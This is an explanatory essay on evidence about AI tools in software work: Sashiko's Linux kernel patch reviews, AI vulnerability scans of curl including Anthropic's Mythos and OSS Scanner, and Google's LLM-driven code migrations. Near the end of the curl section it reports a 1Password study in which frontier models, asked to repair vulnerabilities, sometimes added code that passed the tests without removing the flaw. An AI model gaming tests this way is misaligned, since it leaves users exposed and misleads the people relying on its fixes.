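Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had fixed after the faulty code entered the kernel. Fixes for such bugs usually carry a tag naming the change that caused the problem, so a tester can give Sashiko the original change and see whether it spots the fault. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months earlier. Gushchin credits the rise to improvements in the models, the review process and the subsystem guidance. In November Google reported 75.8% on nearly 1,000 past bugs, using its newer model Gemini 4 Carbon.

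Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, and the documentation concludes that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above human level. The test can't show that, because it contains only bugs that people missed, which makes the human score zero by construction. In a hypothetical example, patches contain 10,000 bugs and reviewers catch 9,000. If Sashiko finds 530 of the remaining 1,000, the total caught rises from 90% to 95.3%, and the number missed falls by more than half. That would be a large benefit. But the test result would be the same whether Sashiko could find 8,500 of the 9,000 bugs that reviewers caught or only 3,000. The result therefore supports adding Sashiko to human review, but it doesn't show whether Sashiko could replace human review.

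Some of the newer score's gain since March could also come from memorisation, because a model trained after developers published their fixes may have had those fixes in its training data. In Sashiko's favour, Gushchin notes that some of the 1,000 bugs, such as performance problems, are almost impossible to spot by reading the code, so no reviewer could reach 100%.

The benchmark measures recall. Gushchin admitted at the launch that precision is harder to measure, because nobody has a set of kernel patches known to be perfect, where any complaint would be a false alarm. According to the documentation, false positives are "well within" 20%, based on a limited number of manual checks, and most of them fall in a grey zone.

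### Right once per review, or right every time?

The precision of Sashiko's reviews soon became the main point of dispute. The memory-management developers were arguing about reviews that Sashiko itself had produced. Earlier complaints about AI review bots, such as the one the programmer Jesse Squires published in March 2025, are poor evidence about Sashiko, which was built a year later on newer models.

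Lorenzo Stoakes, one of the maintainers of that subsystem, welcomed Sashiko at first. In a reply to the announcement, Stoakes (2026) called it "definitely very useful as an additional tool" and said he was about to fix bugs it had found in his own patches. But Sashiko was noisier than Mason's instructions run through Claude, and he thought it wasn't ready to send emails. Within days Andrew Morton, who heads the subsystem, proposed accepting no patch set until its author had answered every question in Sashiko's review. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* describes how a thread about tidying up one function turned into a debate about this rule.

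Morton searched for emails in which he had passed on Sashiko's comments. In 22 cases the author replied that the patch needed changes, and in two that it didn't. Morton couldn't tell in one case, and another 10 to 15 emails had not yet been answered. He called this "a really high hit rate".

Stoakes counted ten of the unanswered emails against Sashiko, which gives 22 out of 35, or 63%. His more important objection was that a review counted as a success if at least one comment was right, and a review can contain several. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

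The gap between the two measures can be large. Suppose that every review contains five comments, that each comment is correct with the same probability *p*, and that the comments are independent. A review has no correct comment with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. If 60% of reviews have at least one, then

(1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.4, so *p* = 1 − 0.4^(1/5) ≈ 0.17.

Only about 17% of the comments would be right, and a developer would have to read six to find a good one.

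The assumed five comments per review is higher than the real number. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) extracted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews, or about 2.3 each. The table gives the implied share of correct comments for different review lengths. The last row uses only the 25 authors who had replied to Morton, 22 of whom (88%) agreed to make changes.

| Reviews with at least one correct comment | Comments correct, if 1 per review | If 2.3 per review | If 5 per review |
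|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| 63% | 63% | 35% | 18% |
| 88% | 88% | 60% | 35% |

At 2.3 comments per review, Morton's data imply that between 35% and 60% of comments were right, depending on what the authors who did not respond would have said. Stoakes's estimate of 50% is within that range, so the two men's figures are compatible.

It is also doubtful that the comments are right or wrong independently of one another. If Sashiko understands some patches well and misunderstands others, correct comments will cluster in the same reviews. At one extreme, 60% of the five-comment reviews would be entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, so 60% of all comments would be correct. At the other, each successful review would have exactly one correct comment, so only 12% of all comments would be correct. Readers can therefore infer very little about precision from a per-review success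 rate without also counting the correct comments.

An analysis of 1,500 threads in May 2026 found about 85% true positives and about 10% false positives. If those are shares of comments, Sashiko had improved greatly on Stoakes's 50%. If they are shares of whole reviews with 2.3 comments each, the same calculation gives about 56% per comment, which is barely an improvement. A developer who needs ten minutes to check each comment spends 20 minutes per correct comment at 50% precision, 12 minutes at 85%, and an hour at 17%.

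People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Gushchin points out that many comments identify real issues that are not worth anyone's time, and Stoakes counts irrelevant points as noise. Torvalds, quoted by Mitchell, finds that even when Sashiko flags a harmless line, "there's likely to be a reason for the question". The developer pbonzini (2026), commenting on LWN's article, compares Sashiko's mistakes to a human maintainer's questions and says most developers he had talked to found the rate of mistakes acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own patch sets. pm215 (2026) replied that answering a human's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false positives are "pure loss". This objection was good in April but has weakened since, because Google has used replies from more than 1,500 developers to improve Sashiko's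 instructions and checks.

Developers of ext4, a widely used file system, ran a trial in which Sashiko's reviews went only to the patch authors and the maintainer. The false positive rate satisfied them, so they decided to have the reviews sent to their whole mailing list, as their maintainer Ts'o (2026) explains in *Re: Stop false review statements*. He compared Sashiko with a testing bot that Intel had run for the kernel, which developers accepted even though it was closed source because its reports were useful and rarely wrong. He also called Sashiko better than most human reviewers. Another developer in the thread asked whether that was true in most cases or in a couple a week, and whether it was true only for ext4. The ext4 result would need checking before anyone applied it to memory management, because the guidance, the code and the reviewers all differ.

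### Do fewer bugs get through?

Correct review comments matter only if they lead to better code. iabervon (2026) suggested in the LWN discussion that Sashiko could catch half the bugs and still make the code worse if developers added new bugs while following its mistaken comments.

Google's November figures measure faults in the code that maintainers accepted, whatever caused them. In the 18 kernel releases before Sashiko, an average of 3.4% of changes needed a follow-up fix within 60 days. The share fell to 2.8% in Linux 7.1 and 2.2% in Linux 7.2. At 85,000 changes a year, a fall from 3.4% to 2.2% means about 1,000 fewer follow-up fixes a year.

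That comes closer to a demonstrated benefit than the benchmark does, but Google itself says it can't attribute the whole fall to Sashiko. The mix of changes may also have shifted. AI tools have filled recent releases with bug fixes, and if small fixes need less repair than new features, the share would drop even if review hadn't improved. The figures also leave out the hours people spent reading Sashiko's comments.

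Google also compared 21,500 individual changes. Of those with a clean review, 0.9% needed a follow-up fix, against 7.6% of those that maintainers merged despite a critical warning. Sashiko's verdict evidently helps predict which changes will need fixes, but a warning can itself prompt somebody to write the follow-up fix, which would inflate the 7.6% figure. More than nine in ten of the changes with a critical warning needed no fix within 60 days. Some of their bugs may take longer to surface, but in many cases the maintainer was probably right to merge the change despite the warning.

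### The reviewers' workload

Stoakes objected mainly to Morton's proposed rule and took care not to blame Gushchin. He had just worked a 13-hour day revising three sets of patches, and Sashiko couldn't apply two of them, although they applied to the memory-management developers' copy of the kernel. Under the rule, those two sets would have had to wait. Sashiko can also produce different comments when it reviews the same patch twice, so an author who had answered every comment might receive new ones. A newcomer might rewrite good code to satisfy a mistaken comment, and a reviewer would then have to undo the damage.

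He also said that a human reviewer who keeps raising bad points gets tired or learns, but a bot can keep making work for others for as long as somebody pays for the computing. He proposed that the maintainers closest to the code should decide which comments matter, and that they should normally consider only the severe ones. Gushchin agreed that nobody should have to answer every comment from an LLM. He asked Stoakes to imagine a system that found all bugs with 20% false positives, and said he would find that attractive. Stoakes replied that they were very far from having such a system, and that the rule had to suit the tool as it was.

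Exelbierd found another source of extra work. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it sometimes reports old bugs that the patch's author didn't write. This happened in 19% of the reviews. In those, old bugs took up 28% of the text on average, and a few reviews consisted mostly of them. These reports are good for the kernel, since somebody ought to fix the bugs, but the job falls to whoever happened to touch the code nearby. Exelbierd had also suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs, but found almost no repetition.

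By November, Sashiko was completing about 1,200 reviews a day across more than 100 mailing lists, but it emailed them only to the 70 or so lists whose maintainers had opted in. If half of those reviews had comments, at the 2.3 per review that Exelbierd found, developers would face nearly 1,400 comments a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 230 hours a day. The kernel's thousands of contributors can share this work, and the bugs they avoid save time later, but the checking still takes time, and nobody has measured how much.

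Patches written with AI are a different burden, and for Stoakes they became the bigger one. In July he wrote that reviewing memory-management patches was "currently very difficult based on volumes". In November he stepped back from those reviewing duties, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports. He blamed the time he was wasting on "AI slop", meaning careless AI-generated submissions, which he estimated at "pretty much half of what I see, if not more". Stoakes himself uses LLMs daily and rates them highly for review but poorly for writing code.

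Stoakes's departure is strong evidence for a point that Sashiko's own makers stress. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) write in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that code review, not code generation, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. If AI makes patches easier to write but no easier to judge, the reviewers' backlog grows. Torvalds sees Sashiko as part of the remedy. He says that AI has made patches harder to trust and that an AI review can restore some of that trust: "AI giveth, and AI taketh away." Sashiko either helped too little or came too late to keep Stoakes from leaving.

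### From reviewing code to fixing it

Reviewing code and fixing it are different tasks, because a reviewer can help by asking a good question, while a fix has to be correct and leave everything else working. Success at one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and in 2025 a sceptic could reasonably have expected AI to be useful for review but not for fixes.

In August 2026 Torvalds called unusually large batches of late fixes a "new normal" and attributed them to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. At that point AI was mostly finding problems, and TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that maintainers could barely keep up. By November AI was also helping to write many of the fixes. Torvalds singled out these fixes when he released a test version of Linux 7.4, according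 to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). In BPF, the subsystem that lets users run small programs safely inside the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered AI bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Torvalds thought the worst of the flood might be over.

Stoakes's complaint appeared in the same week but doesn't contradict Torvalds's account, because Torvalds was looking at changes that had survived review and Stoakes was looking at everything submitted. BPF has also had automated AI reviews for longer than memory management, and Mason spent a lot of time improving the review instructions by reading developers' replies. The reviews may have become useful in BPF first because of this earlier work.

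Bug fixes are also among the easiest code to judge. Somebody has already described the fault, the change is usually small, and a test often shows whether the fault is gone. Torvalds has also posted an AI-assisted patch to speed up the kernel, and Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports that the patch produced a 23-fold gain in a synthetic test. Speed is easy to measure too, although a synthetic test can exaggerate the gain users will notice.

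The reception of larger submissions depends more on who sends them. Most AI-assisted patches come from people the kernel developers don't know, but LWN's *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets* describes two big submissions from respected developers that were received rather differently. Reviewers may trust such developers to have checked the code, and they know that these developers will still be around to repair it. AI makes code easier to produce, but it doesn't give an unknown contributor that reputation.

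Writing code with AI also raises a copyright question that review mostly avoids. In a discussion that Mason (2026) joined, Ts'o observed that the kernel can ignore copyright when an LLM only reviews code, but that the legal status of LLM-generated text is unclear. This legal uncertainty would remain even if the text had no flaws.

The kernel's rules on AI have followed practice. In 2025, when a developer proposed adding configuration files for coding assistants, Stoakes and his colleague Vlastimil Babka wanted an official AI policy first. Babka feared that merging the files would signal that the kernel now accepted AI-assisted contributions and developers had nothing else to consider. The kernel later required developers to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. In October 2026 its maintainers decided to drop that requirement, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI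 Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. She also notes that the developer Jakub Kicinski had secured a budget to run several leading models on each patch to weed out invented problems.

Dropping the tag fits Torvalds's view that AI is a tool like any other, since nobody has to declare which editor they used. But it doesn't show that AI-assisted code is as good as other code, and it will make that harder to find out. With reliable tags, anyone could have compared how often AI-assisted changes and other changes needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, as Google did for changes with and without a warning. Kernel developers gave up an easy way to measure whether AI, already useful for review, is now useful for writing code too.

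## Bug-finding in curl

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, does the same job inside other programs. Daniel Stenberg founded the project, still leads it after almost 30 years, and has worked on it full time since 2019. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and kitchen equipment. A security flaw in curl can therefore affect almost anyone.

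curl's maintainers keep an unusually complete record of the security reports they receive. They publish every report once they have dealt with it, including the wrong ones, a policy that Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls important. Outsiders can therefore count the failures as well as the successes, which they can't do with a promoter's chosen examples.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm, and the maintainers grade each one as low, medium, high or critical. The maintainers use the term "just a bug" for the many reports that describe a real fault but one that would give an attacker nothing useful.

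### Bad reports, then good ones

The curl project ran a bug bounty that paid people who reported vulnerabilities. Six years in, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2025), counted 520 reports. The maintainers had confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 104 (20%) as ordinary bugs. They had marked only 11 as "AI slop", and the rest were wrong in other ways.

Most of the slop came after that count. LLMs let anyone produce a long, plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist, and the bounty gave people a reason to try. Stenberg complained about these reports throughout 2025, and the maintainers ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026) quotes their warning that they would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting their time. But Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes.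 Good and bad reports arrived in the same months, so the slop was at least as much evidence about the people sending it as about the tools.

When the bounty ended, the maintainers also moved security reporting from the website HackerOne to GitHub. They disliked GitHub's system and went back to HackerOne on March 1, but did not restore the bounty.

The reports that arrived from March onwards were much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The confirmation rate had recovered to 15–16%, at or above its 2024 level, and many more of the remaining reports described real bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

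Removing the money probably explains part of this. The flood of reports ended in February, though Stenberg thought the move to GitHub might have contributed. But it can't explain why people then sent more reports than ever, and better ones, without being paid. Better tools are the more likely reason. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python, git and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had seen the trend were more likely to answer, but it is hard to see how curl's bounty could have affected so many other projects.

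### The Mythos scan

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that only selected organisations could use it. They received it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes how he signed up for access, waited for weeks, and then accepted when someone who already had the model offered to run a scan for him.

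The results arrived on May 6. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had checked these itself by rereading the code, and Stenberg found the word "confirmed" amusing. After several hours' work, his security team agreed that one of the five was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. They judged another to be just a bug. The other three were false positives because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings they reported. The scan also found about 20 ordinary bugs, which were well explained and included almost no false positives.

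Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But those earlier tools were mostly AI tools too, and products from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl in the previous eight to ten months. In the same post, he called AI analysers "significantly better" than any traditional ones and warned that projects which don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first. Quoting only the remark about marketing makes him look like an opponent of AI bug-finding, which he strongly supports.

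He rates AI analysers so highly because they can use information that the older tools can't. A static analyser examines code without running it, looking for patterns defined by its makers' rules. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find ones that crash it. curl's developers have used both for years, but neither can determine what the code is meant to do.

An LLM can detect mismatches between code and its comments. Suppose a function's comment gives a limit of 255 characters for names, but the code accepts 256. The code is valid, so a static analyser may have no rule against it, and a fuzzer will detect the error only if the extra character causes a crash.

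An LLM can also compare curl's code with what it has learned about the libraries that curl calls and about protocols, the published rules for what programs such as curl should send and accept. For example, curl's code might rely on a library function always returning a result when the library's manual lists cases where it returns nothing. That mistake is hard to see from curl's code alone. LLMs can also examine code for systems on which the maintainers can't run their usual analysers, which matters because curl runs on more than 110 operating systems. They explain the flaw and often suggest a repair, although Stenberg says the repair usually isn't completely right.

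He also noted that the AI tools had found many new instances of familiar mistakes but had never reported a new kind of vulnerability.

### Eleven per cent or 91 per cent

Three of the five Mythos claims failed because of what curl's documentation said. Whether a fault is a vulnerability depends partly on what the project has promised its users and whether anyone would use the program in a way that triggers it. A scan in November required the same judgement on a larger set of claims.

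Anthropic's OSS Scanner examines open-source projects whose maintainers sign up for it. curl joined at the end of October, and on November 5 an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers hadn't yet analysed when Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the verdicts on the 45:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
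- 36 were just bugs;
- 3 were not even bugs;
- 1 was backwards.

If the maintainers had followed the backwards finding, they would have replaced correct code with a worse version and introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

The scanner's precision was 11% (5 of 45 findings) if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% (41 of 45) if any real problem counts.

| Reports | Vulnerabilities | Just bugs | Real problems in total |
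|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty, 520 reports | 15% | 20% | 35% |
| 2026, before the November scan | about 15% | about 43% | about 58% |
| OSS Scanner, 45 claims | 11% | 80% | 91% |

The share of vulnerabilities hardly moved, while the share of real problems more than doubled. A sceptic who looked only at the first column would conclude that nothing had improved since the days before AI. (The November figure is also slightly harsh, because the maintainers had begun to set a higher bar for calling something a low-severity vulnerability.)

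The scanner's method may explain why it did so much better on one measure than the other. Each finding came with a reproducer, a set of steps or a small program that triggers the fault. It automatically checks that the program misbehaves, but no automatic check can show that the misbehaviour matters. Stenberg says that AI tools are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

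Critics can also mix up the two measures. Partway through the assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that curl had decided that 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and used this to question the 94.2% true positive rate reported by Anthropic. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, was right that the maintainers had rejected most of the claims as stated, but by the end of the assessment, 36 of the 40 rejected claims had turned out to describe real bugs.

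A precision of 91% doesn't demonstrate a benefit. If each report took an hour to assess, that would be nine hours for each of the five vulnerabilities, or about 66 minutes for each of the 41 real problems. That could be time well spent on bugs that hurt users, but no user had ever run into most of these. Stenberg found them so trivial that he thought curl might reconsider taking part if future scans were similar.

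### Was Stenberg right about Mythos?

Stenberg limited his verdict on Mythos to one codebase and said that the model might be much better on others. Even for curl, the number of bugs found is a poor way to rank the tools, because Mythos came after the others. Suppose a program contains 300 bugs. The first tool finds 200, and the maintainers fix them. A second, better tool would have found 250 of the original 300, including 180 of the 200 already fixed. It now finds only the other 70 and looks much worse. Stenberg himself noted that the first tools had many more and easier bugs to find. A fair comparison would require running the tools on the same version of curl, from before the fixes.

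In early June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in a collaboration with OpenAI, presumably using OpenAI's models. According to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026, this work found 22 issues, including one confirmed vulnerability. The Mythos scan had found about 20 bugs and one confirmed vulnerability, so the results look very similar.

Later that month curl's developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, a record for the project. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reported that 14 were of low severity and four of medium, and that one had been in the code since March 2001. Stenberg had planned to announce the Mythos flaw with the same release, so other people and tools found the remaining 17. A few of those may have entered the code after the Mythos scan or been removed before it, but most were probably in the code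 when Mythos scanned it.

These flaws show that the scan had low recall, so its short list did not mean that curl was nearly free of vulnerabilities. Stenberg had already written that the bugs it found were "absolutely not the last bugs to find". The missed flaws also support his view of the model, since other people, most without access to Mythos, were finding them. The main weakness in his evidence is that he saw only one run, which somebody else had set up. A different prompt or a bigger budget might have produced a longer list.

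The most serious flaw of the year does count in Anthropic's favour. On September 15 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a vulnerability found with the OSS Scanner, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours and rated it high severity. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021, the latest in 2023. The maintainers moved their next release forward by two weeks, to October 14, and also fixed 21 lesser vulnerabilities in it. In May Stenberg had taken comfort that every recent vulnerability was low or medium severity, though he didn't rule out another high one.

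Anthropic hasn't said which model the scanner uses, so the September flaw doesn't show that Stenberg misjudged Mythos in May. But it does refute any argument, based on his post, that Anthropic's tools find only trivial faults in well-audited code. It also shows the limits of counting flaws, because one high-severity flaw may matter more than dozens of low-severity ones. AISLE's engineers used their own AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found. They also wrote several dozen changes to curl themselves. Stenberg credits both the tools and the skilled people behind them.

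Anthropic had made a broader claim than Stenberg could test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a vulnerability from developing an exploit, which means turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch called this a major advance. The curl scan provides no evidence for or against it, because nobody asked the model to attack anything. "Primarily marketing" is therefore too strong a verdict on the whole announcement.

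Epoch was much less sure about finding vulnerabilities, the skill Stenberg did see. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were suddenly looking much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch used curl as perhaps the hardest case available and quoted Stenberg's verdict. It slightly misreported his result as four false positives, when he had counted three false positives and one ordinary bug.

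Epoch thought the practical gain in bug-finding was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Later data cast doubt on the severity claim. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He suspects that a prompt written by an expert on severity would give more accurate ratings. For curl, the OSS Scanner gave 44 of 45 findings the lowest severity rating, but most of those still turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

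### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect users until someone fixes it, and an attacker who also finds it could exploit it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's count from Anthropic's public ledger. By November 2, seven months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic's tools had produced 37,966 findings in open-source software, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed.

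That is 0.6%, but the share depends heavily on what one counts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared Garrity's numbers with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had published fixes for 629 findings, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. He also pointed out that most of the 37,966 had never reached a maintainer.

| Fixes counted | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
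| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | All 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| 629 that maintainers had patched | All 37,966 findings | 1.7% |
| 629 that maintainers had patched | The 5,087 reported to maintainers | 12% |

The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers are coping because it covers only reported flaws, and nobody can fix a flaw without knowing about it. Even by that measure, about seven in eight flaws were still open. The figures also leave out flaws that companies find and fix in their own products. Anthropic gave examples in May, including a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. Companies like that can assign paid staff to the work, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

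The gap may still be growing. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to the ledger, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. The number marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Garrity had warned in September that the longer Anthropic held on to findings, the more often somebody else would find and fix the same flaws first. But Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches, so some of these changes may have been recorded late.

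Most findings are waiting for a person to check them. Outside security firms had examined 6,376, about 17% of the total, and Anthropic's 94.2% true positive rate covers only those. The rate also counts duplicates and findings that maintainers decline to fix as correct, so it is more comparable to curl's 91% than to its 11%. In October Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It launched the OSS Scanner partly for this reason, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Maintainers get the information sooner this way, but they have to do the checking themselves.

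Cornelißen helps run a much smaller scanning programme that checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported in 15 projects. He has an obvious interest in this comparison, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. But the comparison suggests that maintainers can act on AI findings when somebody else has checked them first.

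curl's maintainers are faster than most. When Stenberg described the November scan, they had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems. The pace has been hard on them, though, and better reports have made the work heavier in one respect. A false report costs only the time needed to reject it. For a real vulnerability somebody must also write the fix, work out when the flaw entered the code, and publish a detailed advisory. In May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Eighteen arrived within 24 hours on one public holiday, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

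The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could rest. Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. Since October 26 they have asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly, hoping that others will help. This gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, which Stenberg regrets but sees no way to avoid. When people tell him to ignore anything that AI produced, he answers that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

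AI could close the gap if it fixed flaws as well as it finds them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, researchers at the security company 1Password, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. They varied the instructions and the amount of help, and counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw and left the program's other behaviour unchanged. Both models had low success rates. They often closed some routes but missed others, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

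A tool can show that a flaw exists by finding one way to trigger it, which a reproducer can confirm. A repair has to block every way, including those nobody has tested, so passing the same reproducer is much weaker evidence that the repair works. Six deliberately difficult cases can't show how AI does on ordinary bugs, and both models are now several months old. By November, AI was helping to write many of the accepted fixes in the Linux kernel. At curl that month, a few of the OSS Scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

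## Refactoring, migration and rewriting

Repairing a vulnerability is hard to automate partly because nobody has a complete list of the ways to trigger it. Refactoring is easier to check, because the program should do the same things as before. With a few intended exceptions, this is also true of migration (moving a program to a new library, data format or language version) and porting (rewriting it in another language). In each case, a developer can run the old and new programs on the same input and compare the results. The compiler also rejects pieces that don't fit together, and the old code's tests catch many accidental changes, so a coding agent can correct many of its own mistakes.

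### The editing commands of 2010

*Many coding tasks can be automated*, a blog post by a programmer with little patience for AI enthusiasts, proposes a modest standard for agents based on IntelliJ, a Java editor the programmer's employer bought in 2010. Renaming something in IntelliJ updated every place that used it, and pasting code into another file also added the references it needed. The programmer asks whether Claude Code matches or beats these features, and answers "a qualified yes".

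An agent can do such jobs even in languages like Haskell, which never had enough paying customers for a company to build comparable tools. But it is slower than a real editing command and often has to compile and correct its changes repeatedly. If the programmer could use AI for only one thing, it would be cleaning up code under the direction of somebody who knows what good code looks like.

This is one person's impression, but it compares the tool with a stated alternative. The old rename command is probably still better for renaming a Java function, since it is immediate and works from an exact model of the program. An agent is more useful when the places that need changing don't share a name or a pattern that a simple rule could match.

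### Widening a number

Google had a migration of this kind. Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, explain it with an invented toy shop that gives every toy an ID number. The shop stores each ID in 32 bits (binary digits), so no ID can exceed 2,147,483,647, and a growing shop will eventually run out. Changing the ID's declared type to 64 bits takes one line, but then all the code that uses the ID has to cope with larger numbers. Google's system does this in five steps:

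1. **Find the uses.** The system looks up every reference to the ID, then every reference to those references, up to five steps away. It deliberately collects too many places, and then filters out those that clearly don't matter.
2. **Edit.** It gives an LLM the whole file, the suspect line numbers and a short instruction in English. It tries three times for each file.
3. **Compile.** It throws away edits that change only the spacing, or that don't compile.
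4. **Test.** It runs the existing tests and discards edits that make them fail.
5. **Review.** A developer checks the surviving edits, makes the failed ones by hand, and sends everything to the team that owns the code.

Compiling and testing can both miss a mistake. Suppose the shop marks its newer toys by setting the leftmost bit of the ID to 1. Counting from zero on the right, that bit is in position 31 in a 32-bit number and position 63 in a 64-bit number, so a line of code that reads position 31 has to read position 63 after the migration. If everybody forgets to change that line, the compiler won't report an error, because a 64-bit number also has a position 31.

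The tests may not fail either. When a computer widens a number from 32 to 64 bits, it fills the new bits with copies of the old leftmost bit. Bits 31 and 63 are therefore the same for any ID that fits in 32 bits, so the wrong code gives the right answer.

| ID used in the test | Bit in place 31 | Bit in place 63 | Does the test expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0 | 0 | No |
| −5 | 1 | 1 | No |
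| 3,000,000,000 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 10,000,000,001 | 0 | 0 | No |

Google knew that small test values were a problem, so it told the model to replace them with IDs above ten billion. The example in its instruction was 10,000,000,001, which happens not to expose this mistake. A reviewer who knows why the code uses 31 has a better chance of catching it. Letting the model edit the tests is also risky because a model that misreads the code can repeat the error in the tests.

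### What Google saved

Over 12 months, three Google developers used the system to migrate 39 IDs, which took 595 code changes. The LLM produced at least the first version of 74% of these changes, and people then edited about half of those. The LLM made 69% of the edits, counted in characters. Character counts are a rough measure of effort, since a two-character edit, such as changing 31 to 63, can take an hour of thought.

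The three developers estimated that the system halved the total time compared with earlier manual migrations, one of which had taken about two years for a single ID. Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is weak. Nobody recorded the hours, there was no control group, and the developers had helped shape the system with their feedback. The estimate also doesn't separate the LLM's effect from that of the rest of the system. In the earlier migration, developers had searched for the ID by name and started the tests themselves, so better searching and automatic testing would have saved time even without an LLM.

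*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes several migrations. It counts a migration as a success only if AI saves at least half the time for the whole job, including finding the code, reviewing the edits and releasing them. This standard is close to what the sceptics ask for, although the time savings are again mostly estimates. In one migration, Google moved 5,359 files of old tests to a newer testing library in three months and committed about 87% of the AI-written code unchanged. Google had considered using older tools that rewrite code by fixed rules, but there were too many special cases.

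In another migration, which replaced a date and time library, technical leads estimated that AI saved about 89% of the time on small groups of connected files. The migration was unfinished and large groups were still causing problems, so the estimate covers only the easier part of the work.

The speed of human reviewers limited the test-library migration, and Google held back changes to avoid overwhelming them. Developers of the database RavenDB had the same experience when they used AI to port new features from their C# code to versions for other languages. According to *Replacing developers with GPUs*, a post by one of them, the AI did most of the work within minutes, but a developer still had to do the last 10–15% and review 2,000 lines of mostly dull code.

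### What agents do in open-source projects

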